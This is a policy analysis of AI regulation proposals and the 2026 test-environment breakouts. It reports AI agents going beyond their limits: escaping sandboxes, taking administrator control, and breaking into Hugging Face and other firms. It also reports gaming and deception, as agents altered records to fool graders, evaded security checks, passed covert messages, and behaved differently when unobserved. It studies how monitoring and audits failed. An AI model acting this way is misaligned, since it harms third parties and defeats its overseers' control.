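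The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on another plan that would bar anyone from releasing a model without approval. It argues that this rule would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

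The workload seems manageable for CAISI. If five companies each released a model every 110 days, it would face about 17 releases a year. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 17 reviews of that size would occupy five or six people full time. A complete evaluation would take far more work than reviewing a safety case, but even ten times as many people would make a small agency by federal standards. Recruiting them would be hard, because the companies under review want to hire the same people.

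The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company whose agent broke into someone else's systems could not avoid liability by showing that it never told the agent to do so. This liability needs no capability threshold, because a court would look at what happened. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability is what would give the other duties consequences, but considers it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. Liability would also do little about a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for.

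The draft's most unusual power would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The option to limit inputs is useful because computing power is easier to measure than capabilities. METR needed eleven weeks and private data to estimate how fast one company's models were improving, whereas an inspector could meter the computing power in a data centre. However, a limit on computing power would not stop a company from improving its methods.

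Among several narrower bills, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human involvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Another would require a way to shut AI systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for another 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, those measures would start in the autumn of 2028, about five release cycles later.

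### Nuclear hazard categories and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would copy nuclear hazard categories and resident examiners into law. Both come from older industries, which shows that a dedicated AI statute can consist largely of existing practice.

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm an accident could do. Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 facilities could cause significant harm across the site, and Category 3 facilities could cause only local harm. The department assigns these categories on the assumption that safety equipment does not work, so an operator cannot get a less hazardous category by promising effective filters. Facilities in more hazardous categories need more demanding analysis, which the department must approve.

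This order would suit AI well. An assessor would first determine what a model could help an attacker do with its safeguards off, and the law would then set the developer's duties based on that finding. The developer could still argue that its safeguards made the model safe to release, but could not use them to avoid scrutiny.

The nuclear method of measurement transfers less well to AI. A nuclear operator can find a facility's preliminary category by comparing the amount of each radioactive material on site with a published table. Plutonium can be weighed, and inspection doesn't change the result. There is no comparable table for knowledge of virology, and a model's apparent ability depends on how hard the tester tries to bring it out. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

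Resident examiners could help with that. An examiner who works at the company all year could see whether staff stopped testing when the results became inconvenient, and could compare the tested model with the one in use. Schiff (2026) made a similar case in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and asking for a law that applied to every company, not only to volunteers. Examiners could still grow too friendly with the staff, as they can in banks.

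### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's announcement of 10 November is a good test of whether a legislature could write a threshold into law. The company's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and a speed-up counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it. In its amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and that it based this conclusion on its expectations and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

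Suppose a statute set the threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress and counted only observed progress. METR's public estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes values on both sides of 2, the state would lose if it had to prove that the pace exceeded the threshold, and the developer would lose if it had to prove that the pace was below it. The law's effect would depend less on the number than on who had the burden of proof. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act put that burden on the government, while a licensing law normally puts it on the applicant.

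A threshold based on expectations applies before the danger arrives. This matters for automated research, because by the time a regulator had proof, it might be dealing with a much stronger model. But expectations are hard to check. Two companies with identical models could make different forecasts, and the threshold might then apply only to the more candid one. Anthropic announced its forecast although no law required it to. If the announcement had triggered a halt, its lawyers would probably have reviewed the forecast much more closely.

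Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to file their forecasts so that a regulator could compare them with later results. Forecasts could then trigger early duties, such as more frequent reports and outside access, while a suspension would still require observed evidence.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called in late November for standards to keep people in control of the future. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits that would rise over time, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity as a measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

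Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the probabilities for four words were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product would be 1/256, the geometric mean 1/4 and the perplexity 4. The model would have done about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

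The test is attractive to a regulator because it costs little to run, gives a single number, and does not require anyone to agree on which tasks matter. A regulator could use unpublished text that no developer had trained on. The number depends on the text and on how a model splits words into pieces, so a law would have to specify both.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

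All three objections look sound. Developers lower perplexity mainly in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions. A company near the limit could therefore stop improving the first stage, put its effort into reinforcement learning, and report the same perplexity to the regulator while its models became more dangerous.

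A developer could also game perplexity simply, by making the model's probabilities slightly more even. The model would still rank the same word first and lose almost no ability, but its perplexity would rise, so it would appear to predict less well. An examiner with access to the weights could correct for this, but an outsider who had to rely on the developer's figures might not notice it.

OpenAI could reply that an imperfect limit is better than none, and that developers could combine perplexity with other measures. That seems right if the limit is used only to decide when to examine a model more closely. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure of danger, because it does not distinguish skill at poetry from skill at making pathogens. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate at each step.

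### Arguments for and against fixed thresholds

The first argument for setting thresholds in law is clarity. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's own rule required for GPT-5.3-Codex. They would have had much less to argue about if the rule had been a published score on a test run by someone other than OpenAI. Developers would also benefit, because each would know that its competitors faced the same threshold.

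The other main advantage of a legal threshold is that someone outside the company controls it. A developer can change its own threshold as a model approaches it, and can usually give a respectable reason. Developers can lobby a legislature or agency too, but they would have to argue in public, before officials with no commercial interest in the model.

Critics reply that test results can be wrong. A law might, for example, forbid the release of any model that scores 50% or more on a 100-question test about pathogens. A model whose true ability is 45% would still reach 50% by luck about 18% of the time, and one whose true ability is 55% would score below 50% about 13% of the time. If a developer could retake the test with fresh questions and keep the lowest score, the more dangerous model would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts.

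Better test design would solve much of this. With 1,000 independent questions, the weaker model would cross the threshold by chance less than once in a thousand tests, and a rule that every attempt counts would stop developers from rerunning the test until their model passed. Neither change helps if the questions measure the wrong thing. A model could answer them all and still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work, or fail many of them and still supply the one step an attacker was missing.

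Developers would also try to keep their models just under the threshold. A company might remove only the knowledge the test covers and leave related knowledge in place, much as German banks' risk estimates became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often would make this harder, but the threshold would lose some of the clarity that justified fixing it.

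The risk that a test score will become obsolete is a strong reason not to put it in a statute, which Congress may not revisit for a decade. It is a much weaker objection to letting an agency set the score and making it expire after, say, six months unless the agency renews it. An expired threshold could leave a dangerous model unregulated, so the law would need a default, such as requiring a full review of every covered model until a new threshold was ready.

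The consequences attached to a threshold matter more than its precision. If crossing it triggers an automatic ban, an error could cost a developer billions of dollars or let a dangerous model through, and both sides will dispute every question. If crossing it instead requires outside experts to examine the model before release, a false alarm delays the release by a few weeks. The amber zone for banks' trading models works in a similar way. Current tests seem good enough to trigger an expert review, but not to replace the experts' judgement.

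Legislators could also make certain events trigger legal consequences. The July FRONTIER text counts theft of model weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. An investigator can usually establish whether such an event took place, which is easier than measuring how much a model would help a novice. A law could require the developer to suspend the model until an outsider had found the cause. But this duty would apply only after the safeguards had failed.

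## The 2026 test-environment breakouts under each approach

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. A law requiring developers to suspend a model after losing control of it would probably have applied several times that year. No such law existed, and neither the companies' audits nor the AI laws in force prevented the break-ins.

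### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that it had several chances to stop the tests:

- **About 26 May:** An internal team noticed that agents in training runs were leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and that some had reached the internet.
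- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The service had broken down, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
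- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

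Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude used basic methods to get into three organisations' systems, and in the most serious case it reached several hundred rows of real data.

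In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure, because Claude kept stating that everything it found was part of a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task.

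Meta confirmed a break-in of its own in August, according to CNN. Google confirmed one in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

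### A security audit would probably have missed the sandbox

No company has published an audit or safety case covering these environments from before the break-ins, so any claim about what one would have found is an inference.

A SOC 2 audit would probably not have covered the test environments, because management usually limits the audit to the service that customers use. Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, and OpenAI says its incident did not affect customer data either. Keeping tests away from customer data is good security, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to leave the test environment out of the audit. Anthropic could also have left out Irregular's part, because SOC 2 lets management exclude a supplier's controls if the report discloses this.

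If OpenAI had included its sandbox in the audit, an auditor could have found some weaknesses. Many of the agents shared one set of login details for the software service, although security auditors normally expect separate accounts with as little access as possible. The auditor might also have sampled the 27 June alert and asked why the test continued. But the report would probably have come out months later, and no checklist could have included the software flaws that the agents used in July, because nobody knew about them yet.

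### A safety case would have had to justify the isolation

Anthropic acknowledges that testing a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. A safety case for such a test would therefore have needed an argument roughly like this:

1. **Top claim:** the test will not harm anyone outside the company.
2. The model has no route to the internet.
3. If it finds one, monitoring will alert staff in time.
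4. Staff will then stop the test.

OpenAI's second claim would have been weak from the start. The sandbox relied on ordinary software to contain the models, and OpenAI was running the test because it did not know how good the models were at breaking software. A competent reviewer should have noticed that the argument assumed a limit on the ability the test was meant to measure.

By late May the second claim was also false, and the fourth failed on 27 June. Before resuming the tests on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to explain why two days of repairs were enough. An outside regulator might well have rejected that explanation. Without an outside regulator, the people who decided to resume the tests would probably have accepted the safety case too.

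Anthropic's second claim needed only a simple check, which neither company had made. Anthropic later wrote that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem. Writing a safety case would have prompted that check if the companies had taken the work seriously. But both companies believed that the environment was isolated, and they could have written that into the safety case without testing it, much as the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe.

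### A control audit would have caught one fault more easily than the other

An auditor testing Anthropic's controls could have opened a machine in Irregular's environment and tried to load a public website. This test takes minutes and would have exposed the fault if the auditor had picked an affected machine.

Reading a sample of finished tests would have worked much worse. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. A random sample of 25 runs would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of the six, and even a sample of 10,000 would have missed them all about 64% of the time. For rare failures like this, auditors should test the safeguard itself.

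OpenAI's sandbox might have passed the website test, because its network controls blocked at least one direct attempt to get out. The agents then went around them. To find that weakness, the auditor would have needed skilled attackers, and perhaps AI models as capable as the ones in the test. Testing the response to alerts would have been easier. The auditor could have staged an escape and watched whether anyone stopped the run.

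Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. An auditor applying the standards for financial controls might have called such lapses a material weakness in June, before anyone outside the company was harmed.

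OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, review the models' behaviour afterwards. But Mission Local reports that the review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A control audit would have started with those subjects. Anthropic has given METR broader access for its own incidents, including transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and interviews in which staff may share confidential information.

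### Four kinds of reportable incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. The table applies the Illinois General Assembly's wording to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
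| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when little was known, and found every part of the fourth category uncertain. The evidence of deception is stronger now. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated graders. However, it saw little sign that they were trying to fool people, and it says the official logs stayed intact. METR and Redwood found that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented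 the Hugging Face breach*.

The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception seems better.

They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. The damage at Hugging Face was tiny compared with the $1 billion in the law. But the condition concerns risk, and hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without instructions. OpenAI called the abilities the agents showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". That seems a reasonable basis for a report.

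California's emergency office disagreed, and one of its deputy directors told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before OpenAI and its reviewers had published their findings on deception, but the office later defended the law's limits to Mission Local, saying not every cybersecurity incident at an AI company should be reportable.

Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what Claude had done. Deception could still be an issue with Mythos 5, because Anthropic found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Whether the incident was reportable could therefore depend on whether the model believed what it wrote. Anthropic's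 researchers studied that question for weeks without reaching a firm answer, but a developer in New York or Illinois will have 72 hours to report after forming a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

Arnold and Llerena object that developers may need to investigate an event to find out whether they have to report it, when reports are meant to start investigations. They would have reporting rules cover unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no one is hurt.

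### When a report would have helped

A duty to report the Hugging Face break-in would have added little. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and counting from 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to report in California, or until 23 July under a 72-hour rule. The Illinois form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short statement, which is less than OpenAI disclosed.

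An earlier report could have made more of a difference. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access, and OpenAI's legal team had learned of the access on 26 May, California would have had a report by 10 June, a month before agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. A reporting duty works only if the people who notice a problem tell the people who file the reports, so it depends on the internal controls that auditors test.

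California might also have learned something from developers' regular summaries of their internal risk assessments. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state emergency office's (Cal OES) page on the law, quotes the duty to provide these summaries as covering "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, so a developer that never assessed the risk of an escape would have had no assessment of it to summarise.

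Stricter rules could also make companies less open. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter argues that rules that accidentally discourage voluntary reports could leave both government and industry less informed. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this concern, because it disclosed more than California required and the state sued it over the same events in November. But a broad reporting duty would remove the advantage of staying silent. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise some reports, which would suit near misses better than a break-in at a named company.

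### The EU's rules and the research exemption

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly meet this definition, although an incident involving stolen personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights rules. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

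The bigger dispute is over whether the rules apply to tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Next Web notes that the duty to report begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says its main model was never on the market. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests it regularly runs before release.

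There are three possible replies. First, OpenAI's August report described GPT-5.6 as commercially available, so if it was already on the European market in July, the Act might cover at least that model's part in the attack. Second, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would be odd if everything before release were exempt. Third, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. This reply is probably the weakest, because the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company meant its models to leave the simulation.

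The exemption sensibly spares a university from filing reports on ordinary research, where the model never leaves its computers, but it makes much less sense once a model has broken into someone else's computers during a test. The Commission could reasonably argue that such a test is no longer only research, but a court may apply the exemption as written.

The Commission seems ready to try. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews first reported the investigation on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One security question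 was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would let the Commission act even if neither company had a duty to report the incidents.

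OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission would not say when it received the report, which the law requires "without undue delay". Under the Commission's guidance, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

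The next table gives the most likely reading for each event, as if all three state laws had been in force.

| Event | Reportable under the state definition? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Arguable, but California said no | Disputed, because the main model was never on the market |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Probably not | OpenAI filed a report |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Probably not | Disputed, because the tests came before release |
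| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Probably not | Unclear |
| Meta and Google | Probably not | Unclear |

### Why the incidents cannot settle the comparison

The breakouts support using existing assurance methods, since an ordinary check could have found Anthropic's fault and a safety case would have put OpenAI's weakest assumption in writing. They also support legislation as a source of authority, because neither company was required to let anyone make those checks or stop a test when a safeguard failed.

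But these incidents suit existing assurance unusually well. Security auditors already know how to check whether a test machine can reach the internet, and the question has a definite answer. If a model had given novices too much help with a pathogen, auditors would have had no agreed criteria, and it would have mattered more who had the power to decide how much help was too much.

The laws had little chance to work. New York's law was not yet in force, Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition was too narrow, but a legislature can widen it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have done so for federal reports.

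The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. An auditor or inspector at OpenAI in June would have seen the alert among many others, without knowing which one would matter.

Finally, the known incidents may not be typical. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to report, and within about two months Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins.
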